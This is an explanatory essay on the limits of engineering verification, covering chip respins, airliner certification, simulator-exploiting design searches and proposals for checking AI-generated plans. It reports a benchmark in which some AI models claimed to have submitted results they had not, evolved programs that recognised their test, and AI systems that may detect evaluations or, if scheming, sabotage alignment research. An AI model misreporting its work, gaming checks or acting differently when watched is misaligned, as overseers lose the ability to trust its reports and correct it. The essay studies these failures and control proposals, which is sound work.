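Mistakes in a chip's logic are still the most common reason for a respin. SemiWiki reports that the next most common reasons in the 2022 survey were problems with analogue circuits, power consumption, clock signals and factory yield. Clarke notes in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that yield, reliability, safety and security errors were rising in 2024. An executive at Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70 per cent of respins come from design errors due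 to changes in the specification. Designers may have checked such a chip correctly against the earlier specification, so a respin doesn't always mean that a check failed. The executive added that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

Other faults appear only when the parts work together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail because of interactions between hardware, software and power supply, even if every block passed its own checks and the software started up correctly in a simulated chip.

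Chipmakers test their first chips in a laboratory before selling any, so a fault causes expense and months of delay rather than deaths. They can therefore tolerate a success rate of 5 per cent, which would be unacceptable for airliners on their first passenger flight. The first chip is more like the A380's test wing, which also failed and needed reinforcing. In both industries, physical tests often reveal problems that calculations before manufacture missed.

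A closer equivalent to a crash is a fault that gets past every check and reaches the product. Siemens EDA reports that such faults have increased in FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The maker can often still correct the fault by sending customers a new configuration.

### Downer's argument

Airliners do much better than chips on their first day in service. In his book *Rational Accidents*, John Downer asks how anyone can know this in advance. Like Butler and Finelli, he starts from the point that no test can run long enough to demonstrate the required reliability.

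Engineers have to infer a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours from much shorter tests and from models. Each inference depends on their judgement about which of the many differences between the test and real service they can ignore. They might judge correctly 99 times in 100, but that is nowhere near enough to support a claim about so low a rate.

Yet airliners are about as safe as their makers claim. Downer concludes that the makers' confidence comes from service experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, fly them for tens of millions of hours, investigate the failures and correct the causes. When they present a new model, they and the regulator rely mostly on its resemblance to the old one, even though the paperwork consists of tests and calculations.

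Some accidents happen even though everyone behaved sensibly, because a belief that was reasonable at the time was false. Downer calls these epistemic accidents. His main example is the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in 1988. Its designers had expected a crack in the skin to turn when it reached a reinforcing strip, opening a small flap that would let the air out safely. Instead, many small cracks had joined up along a row of rivets. Better inspections might have prevented that accident, but Downer argues that no procedure can remove every false belief, because nobody knows which beliefs are false. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in unfamiliar designs.

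### The case for tests and models

Downer's critics can reply that tests do much more than supply paperwork, because they find faults, such as the weak joint between the 787's wing and body, that engineers fix before any passenger flies. The physics in the models also applies to new shapes. If safety came mainly from experience, new designs should do badly at first, but many have not.

The Boeing 777 is perhaps the best example of regulators trusting a new aircraft before it had a service record. It was Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, and its engines were unusually large. Regulators normally required twin-engine aircraft to build up a record with airlines before flying far from an airport. In 1995, the FAA let the 777 fly up to three hours from an airport as soon as it entered service, based largely on tests and analysis. No passenger died in a 777 accident for the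 next 18 years.

Downer could answer that the 777 was still a metal tube with two engines under its wings, so most of what manufacturers had learned from earlier aircraft still applied. Testing also missed at least one danger. In January 2008, ice in the fuel of a British Airways 777 restricted the flow to both engines as the aircraft approached Heathrow, and it landed short of the runway. Everyone survived. Investigators found that the aircraft met the certification requirements, which did not cover this danger because nobody had recognised it. The accident closely fits Downer's account of reasonable false beliefs, but it fits his emphasis on experience less well, because more than twelve years of airline service had not revealed the problem.

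The long fall in accident rates can't settle the dispute, because simulations, tests, cockpit warnings and pilot training all improved over those fifty years while experience accumulated. Barnett doesn't claim to have separated the causes.

A better test would compare the early accident records of novel designs with those of close derivatives. If Downer is right, novel designs should have more accidents caused by design, and the excess should shrink as the fleet gains experience. If tests and models are enough, there should be little difference. The researchers would have to grade each design's novelty before knowing which aircraft crashed, or they could fit the grades to the outcomes, as happened with the thirty-year bridge cycle. For structures, they could use the FAA's existing categories of new, similar new and derivative designs.

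There are too few new aircraft types to show reliably whether novelty makes accidents more likely. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that faults in established designs cause one fatal accident in 100 million flight hours, and that novelty makes such accidents ten times as likely. A hundred aircraft of a new type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 900,000 hours in three years. The expected number of accidents is 0.09, so there is a 91 per cent chance of having none despite the tenfold risk. Researchers would need about 33 such types to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one accident. The 777's early record is therefore much weaker evidence against Downer than it looks.

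Less serious failures are more common, so they would allow manufacturers' predictions to be tested sooner. Two battery failures on the 787 were enough to reject Boeing's predicted failure rate. A researcher could count such failures across many new systems and compare each system's failure rate with the one its manufacturer had predicted.

Downer's negative claim is much better supported than his positive one. Arithmetic shows that testing alone can't establish such low failure rates, but nobody has yet shown how much of the remaining confidence comes from experience and how much from physics.

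### Designs that never entered the record

Accident rates also leave out designs that manufacturers abandoned or corrected before certification. If checks stopped many dangerous designs, accident rates understate the value of the checks. Manufacturers may also have dropped unusual designs because they expected trouble getting approval. In that case, the good safety record is partly due to their caution, and we can't tell from it how well the checks would have worked on those designs.

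For the same reason, the rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights applies only to aircraft like those it was measured on. It is strong evidence about next year's flights in the present fleet and reasonable evidence about a slightly longer version of an existing model. A very different design, such as an airliner with no separate fuselage, would have to pass many of the same tests, but the rate would not apply to it.

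## When a design is fitted to the check

Most of the designs in the accident record came from people who compared a few alternatives and then checked the one they preferred. A computer can try a million alternatives and keep the one that scores best in a simulation. The simulation is then used to help choose the design as well as to check it, so its errors affect which design is chosen.

### Why the winner is overrated

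Suppose an engineer has many designs for a bracket, all equally strong. A simulator estimates each one's strength with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. If the engineer simulates one design, the estimate is right on average. If the engineer simulates ten and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5*s* on average, because the designs' estimates differ only in their errors. The average overestimate rises to 3.2*s* for the best of 1,000 and 4.9*s* for the best of a million, even though the simulator is as accurate as before.

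If *s* is 5 per cent of the true strength, the best of a million designs is overrated by about 24 per cent. A wing that seemed able to carry 1.5 times its limit load could carry only about 1.2 times. It would probably survive ordinary service, but with less than half the safety margin it seemed to have.

The effect is more serious if the simulator is the only thing that stops a bad design, because a search that tests enough weak candidates will probably find one that passes by error. Suppose the bracket needs a strength of 100, every candidate has a true strength of 90, and *s* is 5 (invented numbers). A candidate passes only if the simulator overestimates its strength by at least two standard deviations, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. The check therefore rejects about 98 per cent of these weak brackets, but there is a 21 per cent chance that at least one of ten will pass, and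 at least one of 1,000 almost certainly will.

Real candidates differ in quality, so searching also finds better designs. If their true strengths vary as much as the simulator's errors do, and both are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 will score about 4.6*s* above the average. On average, half of that improvement is real and half is error, so the engineer should count on only half of it.

Designers often ask for the lightest structure that passes the check. A search then removes material wherever the simulator predicts the structure will still pass, including places where the simulator is wrong. It also removes the spare strength that protected older structures against failures the check doesn't cover.

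Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones are so rare. A programming fault can produce an enormous error for a few unusual designs. If one design in 100,000 triggers such a fault, an engineer who tries ten designs has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering it. A search through a million random designs would trigger it about ten times, and would choose one of those ten designs if the fault gave them a perfect score.

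### Searches that exploited simulator faults

This happened repeatedly in early work on evolutionary algorithms, which copy designs with random changes, keep the best scorers and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. In 1997 Robert Feldt used such an algorithm to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft or its pilot. The search almost immediately found controllers with nearly perfect scores. They were creating a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force and therefore no damage.

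Other searches produced designs that exploited errors from coarse time steps. Some of the swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in simulation reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which gave them free energy from the program's accumulated errors. In a later project with soft robots, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search shrank the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the robots sank into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed them out, and they used the push to move. An engineer could catch this error by simulating the finished design again with shorter time steps, but during the search, changing the number of cells also changed the simulation's accuracy.

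William Punch used a well-vetted physical model to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After his physicist collaborators corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Numerical verification would not have helped. The model was presumably good for the arrangements physicists normally studied, but nothing limited the search to those. A lens design had a different problem. It met the formal specification and performed twice as well as earlier solutions, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

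These stories are good evidence that searches can find faults experts have missed, but they can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 surprising anecdotes. Some surprising results were also correct. Babak Hodjat's system solved a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules, so the researchers suspected a fault. They tested every possible input, and the solution was right each time. Most engineering designs have too many possible inputs to be tested this way.

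### An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna

Testing real objects avoids the simulator's faults. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, did this in the 1990s with an FPGA, a type of reconfigurable chip. His paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how he used a 100-cell corner of the chip to evolve a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 without a clock to time them. A computer loaded each candidate circuit into the chip, played it the two tones for a total of five seconds, and measured the output. After two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials, the circuit worked almost perfectly.

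Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A digital model leaves out such effects, and later attempts to simulate the circuit failed to reproduce its behaviour.

The circuit also depended on the conditions of the test. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range of the experiment, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip or open windows cooled it. When Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new position, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored full performance.

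Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. He did not claim this was certain to work, because no experiment could include every combination of conditions.

NASA used evolutionary algorithms to design antennas for its three small Space Technology 5 satellites. According to Lohn, Hornby and colleagues, engineers built the best designs and compared their performance with that of a contractor's hand-designed antenna. Tech Briefs reports that the mission's requirements changed while the first evolved antennas were being tested for flight. The team changed mainly the scoring formulas, ran the algorithms again, and built and tested new antennas within a month. One design passed and flew when the satellites launched in March 2006.

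The antenna was a favourable case because it was small enough to build quickly and engineers could measure its signal directly. They could let the computer generate odd shapes because the decision to fly one depended on tests of the real antenna.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Chip designers can't build every candidate, and even a full computer check can take a long time. To check where they have put a chip's large memory blocks, they have to place millions of smaller parts around the blocks and route the wires between them. Only then can they find out how fast the layout runs and how much power it uses. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in Nature that an AI system could place the blocks in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human experts. The system learned by trial and error from a quick substitute for the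 full check, a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Google used its layouts in the chips that run its AI systems.

A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the method from Google's published code and the paper. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, and commercial software generally did better. They also found that the substitute score was a poor guide to a layout's final quality. If so, a stronger search might improve the score without improving the chip. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked for the software company Synopsys, published similar criticisms.

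Google's researchers answered that the San Diego group had not tested their method properly. The group had not trained the system on other chips first, had used far less computing power, and had stopped some training too early. Its test chips also used older manufacturing technology. These are serious objections, because a method that learns from experience should do worse without it. But the critics can fairly reply that others should be able to reproduce a published claim from the material released with it.

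Nature attached a warning to the paper in 2023, investigated, and then removed the warning and published an addendum in 2024. The two sides still disagree, and outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison because the designs of Google's chips are secret. Google ran the full checks on the layouts and made chips with them, which is good evidence that the layouts work. It is weaker evidence that they are better than layouts from other methods, because nobody manufactures the same chip with two different layouts to compare them.

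### AI agents with a flawed simulator

Newer AI systems can run engineering software themselves. Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, note that most engineering tools evaluate a design that has already been proposed, and that working back from requirements to a design is harder. Their company, P-1 AI, is developing AI for this work. An agent with such tools will naturally propose a design, evaluate it and revise it, so it ends up searching for a design that passes the tool's check. Neema and colleagues also consider it harder to decide which analyses a design needs than to run any one of them, which fits the history of designs failing in ways nobody had listed.

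An agent should notice when its simulator is wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether agents do, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. The task was to measure a material rather than design a product. Each agent received a simulator of heat flow and data from one experiment on a heated plate, and could design four more experiments. It had to estimate three properties, including how well the plate conducts heat, and give a range for each that it was 95 per cent sure contained the true value.

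In some tasks the simulator's mesh or time step was too coarse. In others it left out some of the physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate or heat escaping through the sides. The simulator had no flaw in about 30 per cent of the tasks, so an agent could not do well by always distrusting it. The "real" plate was also a simulation, with finer steps and more physics, so Weston and colleagues knew the right answers exactly.

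The newer models usually dealt well with coarse meshes and time steps, but missing physics was much harder for them. The table shows how often the stated ranges contained the true value in those tasks. An agent that judged its own uncertainty correctly would score about 95 per cent.

| AI model | Usual settings | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
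| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

In one practice task, the plate conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator assumed constant conductivity. The plate's true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's assumption was nearly right, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

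The wrong answers would have been easy to miss. In every task with missing physics, Astra and the current Claude models predicted, to within their stated ranges, a temperature measurement they could not make themselves, with heating at three times the maximum power and duration allowed in their own experiments. Some models had therefore predicted the temperature well with the wrong conductivity, just as a beam model can predict the sag of one beam with the wrong stiffness.

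Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges to allow for a flawed simulator made no difference. Telling them to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate brought their estimates closer to the truth, but they also narrowed their ranges, and the ranges still missed the truth about as often. More reasoning helped these models greatly, although Opus wrote about 13 times as much text to reach 97 per cent. At an even higher reasoning setting, Opus ran out of its text allowance and submitted nothing in 33 of 198 runs, although in 16 of those its output stated that it had submitted its results.

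The benchmark covers only heat flow and has no human results for comparison, so these percentages are not success rates for engineering design. The agents were also trying to measure a property, not to get a high score from the simulator. Their errors show that some models rely too much on a flawed simulator, which is a different weakness from exploiting it, though a design agent could do both.

Weston and colleagues also mention studies closer to modelling real products. In one, AI agents built models of physical systems whose predictions differed systematically from their own data. In another, an agent tuned a model of city surfaces in a way that improved its results but made the processes inside it less realistic, a sign that errors were cancelling out.

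### A car that recognised its test

Some products behave differently when tested. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutated program separately and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The programs still got faster, because they had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he used in the test. He changed the inputs to match those in the normal environment, but this only partly worked, because some programs then used their faster method at random, say half the time, which gave them an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by measuring how fast the programs copied themselves in their normal environment.

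Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to evade a test, whereas nobody had told those programs to do so. Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road.

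Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the difference by driving the cars with instruments on board. In 2014 they reported that on most road routes a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit in a California laboratory. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. The selection effect is different, because a second test with independent errors would usually reveal it.

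Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars under other conditions and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. The software used for the deception was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

American regulators then told manufacturers that the regulators might test any car under conditions it could reasonably meet in normal use. The European Union began to require road tests in 2017, but initially let new models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Although the allowance was partly for measurement error, it shows that a more realistic test can come with a looser limit. AI systems that behave differently when tested raise a similar problem, which can affect both an AI that produces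 designs and the designs themselves.

### Four defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to check the winning design with a different model. In the weak-bracket example, a second simulator with equally large but independent errors would pass the winner only about 2 per cent of the time. This works only if the second simulator is kept out of the search. If the computer can use both results and tries 10,000 weak brackets, about five will pass both.

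The two models' errors also have to be independent. Suppose the first simulator overrates the top-scoring design of 1,000 by 3.2*s*. If the second simulator's errors have the same standard deviation, *s*, and a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, it will overrate that design by 2.6*s* on average. The two results will then differ by only about 0.6*s*, and an engineer may take this agreement as confirmation.

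Physical tests kept out of the search are better evidence, because the real object cannot share a simulator's programming fault. NASA's antenna had to pass such tests. But if designers keep changing a design until it passes, the test becomes part of the search. If a test wrongly passes one bad design in 20, the chance that at least one of 14 bad designs passes is slightly more than half, even if the designers learn nothing from the failures. The tester should therefore count the attempts and change the test conditions between them. A physical test can also be too narrow, as Thompson's circuit shows.

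A third defence is to keep the search inside the validation domain. Astra did something similar when it chose gentle heating, but an engineer who has to approve a furnace can't avoid high temperatures. The boundary is also hard to draw, because each dimension of a part may be within the tested range while the combination is new. A strict boundary would exclude many of the unusual designs that make a search worthwhile. Engineers can allow some of these designs if they require new tests for them, as the FAA does for new structures.

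The last defence is a checker who is independent of the designer. The West Virginia researchers brought their own instruments and chose their own routes. At Sleipner, by contrast, engineers checked by hand only the places that the faulty software had selected. A second AI system may be a less independent checker than it seems, because systems trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Weston and colleagues used two AI models to judge whether an agent had identified the missing physics. The models agreed on 98 per cent of 1,684 answers, but nobody compared their verdicts with human ones, so their agreement does not show how often the judges were right.

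A human checker also has to be able to find the error. Rustell (2025), in *Could AI design a bridge?*, doubts that AI will do the design work while people simply sign it off. He lectures in structural engineering and runs a company that makes AI tools, so he has an interest in promoting AI as an assistant. But his concern is reasonable, because users may lack the skills to validate an AI system and have to rely on the company that built it. He also says clients pay for human engineers partly to have somebody to blame if something goes wrong. If an engineer signs without doing a separate calculation or test, the client has somebody to blame but no additional evidence that the bridge will stand.

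## Whether AI-generated plans in other fields can meet the same conditions

An engineer signing off an AI-generated bridge design can check it with a separate calculation or test. For a plan in another field, there may be no good check. That depends less on whether a person or an AI wrote the plan than on conditions that engineers often take for granted.

### Ten conditions behind the engineering checks

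Engineering checks have worked best when most of the following were true.

- Somebody stated in advance what counts as passing. When the A380's test wing broke at 1.45 times its limit load, everyone knew that it had missed the requirement of 1.5.
- The laws stayed the same whatever the designer did. The ends of the tricell wall at Sleipner had to carry the full load of the water between them, so one multiplication could have exposed the mistake.
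- Engineers knew most of the ways the design could fail. At Tacoma Narrows they did not, and a bridge that met the accepted practice of its day twisted apart in the wind.
- They could check parts separately, as Boeing did in more than 100,000 smaller tests for the 787.
- A realistic test could fail without hurting anyone. Boeing broke the 777's wings in a test hall, whereas de Havilland tested a Comet section that was no longer like the aircraft in service.
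- There was room for a safety margin. A timber beam with twice the strength it needs can survive a formula that is wrong by a fifth.
- Somebody could see the inner state. Scan chains let a tester read a chip's stored values, but OceanGate could not inspect the layers of the Titan's hull.
- The product behaved the same way in the test as in use, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not.
- The checker was independent of the designer. Researchers in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's cars with their own instruments on their own routes.
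- Repeated use supplied feedback. Two battery failures on the 787 were enough to reject Boeing's predicted failure rate.

Adding these conditions up into a score would be a mistake, for the same reason that NASA warns against averaging its credibility factors. The test of Volkswagen's cars had a clear limit, known physics and precise instruments, but one missing condition made the results worthless. Some conditions can partly replace others. A margin covers moderate errors in the model, and feedback can reveal a failure mode that nobody had listed, as it did with ice in the 777's fuel, but only if people survive the first failure and can learn from it.

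### A protocol, a drug, a reform and a training run

Suppose an AI system proposes four things: a laboratory protocol for making a protein, a new drug, a national rent subsidy, and a training run for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its time). The entries in the table are judgements based on the engineering cases, not findings from a study.

| Condition | Laboratory protocol | New drug | Economic reform | AI training run |
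|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated pass criterion | Yes, such as yield and purity | Yes, fixed before the trial | Disputed, because people want different things | For abilities, but not for safe behaviour |
| Laws that ignore the design | Yes | Mostly, though microbes and tumours can become resistant | No, people change what they do | The arithmetic is fixed, but nobody can calculate the behaviour it produces |
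| Known failure modes | Mostly | Many, not all | Some, such as higher rents | Some, and new abilities may bring new ones |
| Separable parts | Yes, step by step | Partly, because organs affect one another | The payment system, but not the effect on rents | The containment, but not the model's behaviour |
| Realistic tests that can safely fail | Yes, unless the material is dangerous | Partly, because volunteers bear the risk | Rarely | Partly, because small models may differ from large ones |
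| Room for margin | Usually | Yes, if the harmful dose is far above the useful one | In the budget | In the containment |
| Visible inner state | Yes, by sampling each step | Partly, from blood tests and scans | Partly, from late statistics | Every number is visible, but few are understood |
| No adaptation to the test | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Independent checker | Yes, another laboratory | Yes, a regulator | Partly | Partly, since late 2026 |
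| Feedback from repeated use | Within days | Yes, but slow for rare harms | Few similar reforms | Yes, but each model is different |

The protocol meets the conditions best. A technician can run it on a small batch alongside the old method, measure the protein after each step, and send the instructions to another laboratory. Thirty runs without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it fails less than about 10 per cent of the time. That evidence would be far too weak for an airliner, but it is good enough when a failure wastes a day. The exception is a protocol that involves a dangerous virus, because one failed test could start an outbreak.

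Drugs go through a process much like aircraft certification, with tests on cells, animals and then growing numbers of people before a regulator decides whether to approve them. These tests can still miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no case, yet among a million later patients there would be about 100. Even a large safety margin can fail to protect people. In 2006, six volunteers in London became seriously ill after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. The human immune system reacted differently from the monkeys', so humans were outside the validation domain of the animal tests. Regulators could use the same trials for an AI-designed drug, and the trials would have the same limitations.

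For the rent subsidy, the most serious gap is that economic relationships can change when the policy does. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. Suppose the reform pays every tenant £100 a month and the number of homes is fixed. A pilot with 500 tenants in a city of 100,000 hardly affects rents, so those tenants keep nearly all the money. Once every tenant receives it, landlords can raise rents by up to £100, and the tenants may keep nothing. Even an accurately reported pilot could therefore give the wrong answer about the full reform. Officials can check that the payments reach the right people and that the budget adds up, but predicting the effect on rents is harder.

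An AI training run meets some of these conditions but not others. Developers own the computers, can repeat the calculation, and can read every one of the model's internal numbers, which is better access than any test engineer has to a chip. But a chip tester knows what values a scan chain should return, while nobody has a list of correct internal values for a model that must not deceive people. There is also no limit load for behaviour to which developers could apply a safety factor of 1.5. AI systems can also respond to being tested, and OpenAI advises developers to track whether their models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

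### Separating planning, judging and acting

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes an arrangement he calls an open agency, in which people give a goal and a budget to AI models that produce many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps while others monitor the results, so that people can revise the plan. Drexler contrasts this with a single AI agent that makes its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out. He thinks an open agency suits work that already needs many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

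This resembles how an aircraft maker works, with designers, test engineers, inspectors and a regulator. It helps meet several of the conditions. A plan that other systems have to follow must be written down, so a checker can read it. Drexler would also reject badly explained plans. Small steps make some failures survivable.

But separate roles do not guarantee independent judgement. Drexler says the same large model could in principle fill any or all of the roles, although he wants the checks to be diverse and independent. If five critics each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies of one model may all miss it nearly as often as a single copy does, just as the three copies of a flight program can all contain the same bug.

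Wentworth's refrigerator example is the harder objection. If the people who set the goal forget a requirement, every planner will ignore it and every critic who judges by the stated goal will approve the plan. Drexler can answer that diverse critics may notice omissions and that monitoring will reveal a plan's bad effects. Both answers work for the timber beam, where somebody might ask about the plaster ceiling, or at least see it crack and replace the beam. For the rent subsidy, people may disagree for years about whether the effects are bad and whether the subsidy caused them. Reading the subsidy plan is not enough either, because people can understand every step without knowing what landlords will do.

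### A proof about a model of the world

David Dalrymple proposed a stricter version in 2022, the open agency architecture. AI systems would help experts to build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, people would agree on what must not happen, and a plan could go ahead only with a proof that it stayed within those limits in the model. In 2024 Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a more general account called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

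- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Where certainty is impossible, the proof can instead put a limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose an AI system decides how much medicine each hospital should order. The world model would describe stocks, delivery times and the range of possible demand. The specification might require that no hospital run out more than once in 1,000 weeks. The AI system would propose an ordering rule and a proof that the rule meets this limit. Finding the rule and the proof could take enormous effort, but a small program could check each step of the proof quickly. For this part of the work, the verification-generation gap is as large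 and dependable as it is for finding a number's prime factors and multiplying them to check the answer.

The difficulty moves to the world model and the specification. Oreskes and her colleagues are probably the strongest critics of such world models, although they were writing about groundwater in 1994. The supply of medicine, like groundwater, is open to influences that nobody has measured. If patients hear of a shortage and start to hoard, demand may go outside the range the model assumes, and the proof, though still correct for the model, no longer applies to the real supply. A finite-element program can likewise solve its equations correctly when they are the wrong equations for the structure.

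The model doesn't need to be exact if it includes a wide enough range of demand and the plan can still pass. The proof then covers every case within the range, as a safety factor covers variation in timber. But if demand could be anything from normal to ten times normal, the only rule that passes may be one that makes every hospital stock so much medicine that some of it expires. For a national economy, a range wide enough to cover what millions of people might do would probably rule out nearly every reform.

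The specification has the same weakness as Drexler's goal. "No hospital may run out" sets no limit on price, so a rule that bankrupts the hospitals could pass. People could add a limit on spending, then more limits as they notice other problems. Building codes grew this way, but over decades and often after a collapse.

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to try this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The guarantees in those industries are a little weaker than they seem, because aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours rests partly on arguments that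 nobody can test.

The programme has since changed direction. An interview published by ARIA (2025) describes how it stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part of the work. The programme would build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, including some for verifying software and hardware, rather than concentrate on controlling physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, developers are now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper, and the emphasis is on making society more resilient. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as programme director.

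ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that is accepting proposals from teams that would use AI to write security-critical software. Machine-checked proofs must support the software's main security properties, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. An attacker who does something those assumptions leave out, such as learning a secret by measuring a chip's power consumption, may break into the software without contradicting the proof. But a program's "world" is mostly a computer that people designed, so it is far easier to model correctly than an economy.

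ARIA says it made the change because AI was progressing rapidly, not because it found that world models don't work, so the change is weak evidence against the original idea. Teams in the programme have also built mathematical models of supply chains and are working with companies to deliver more medicines on time. But nobody has yet shown the full method working on a large, open system. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that Dalrymple told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the realistic course is to control and limit the damage.

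### Doing the checkable work first

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI alignment, offers a way to make progress without a model of the whole world. He asks which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI systems, and sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether a number has improved. They judge what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, by whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether a proof is correct. They can do little except think about conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker.

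Carlsmith therefore suggests first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. AI systems could do a great deal of this work, including research on better ways to check AI systems, such as tools for reading their internal states or detecting deception. People would then use these tools to help judge the conceptual research.

Applied to the four plans, his advice would put the laboratory protocol first and much of the economic reform last. It resembles the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers extend analysis from tested structures to similar ones, and it has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to judge whether the next case is similar enough. Finding that an AI system's experimental work is sound 99 times in 100 does not show how often its philosophy will be sound.

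Carlsmith says that if some AI systems are scheming, meaning that they secretly seek power, people need higher standards for evaluating their research, because such systems may sabotage it or withhold good work. He also discusses common arguments that experiments cannot solve the alignment problem, but does not find them decisive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a strong case against relying on what people have already seen. It argues that a list of worrying scenarios and their warning signs will be incomplete in ways that could be fatal. A system that surpasses people in new ways may do things nobody could have expected. Experiments on today's systems would then be like Crater's tests with small pieces of ice and foam, which were no guide to the large piece that came later.

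This objection is serious, but it applies to every method of checking. Doing the checkable work first at least leaves people better equipped for the rest. The objection would refute only the claim that success on the easy work proves safety on the hard work.

A different problem with Carlsmith's confidence in normal science is that its good record comes from a time when a plausible paper took a lot of work to write. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this work acted as a rough filter, which AI has weakened without making papers much easier to check. Ma cites a report that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference, and benchmarks in which automated checkers missed many significant errors in scientific papers.

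When a larger share of the plans submitted are unsound, the share of approved plans that are unsound can rise sharply, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 90 per cent of unsound plans and pass every sound one. If one in five submitted plans is unsound, about 2 per cent of approved plans will be unsound. If easier generation raises the unsound share of submissions to four in five, that figure becomes 29 per cent. This calculation assumes that nobody is searching for plans that exploit the reviewers' mistakes.

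### Safety cases for training an AI system

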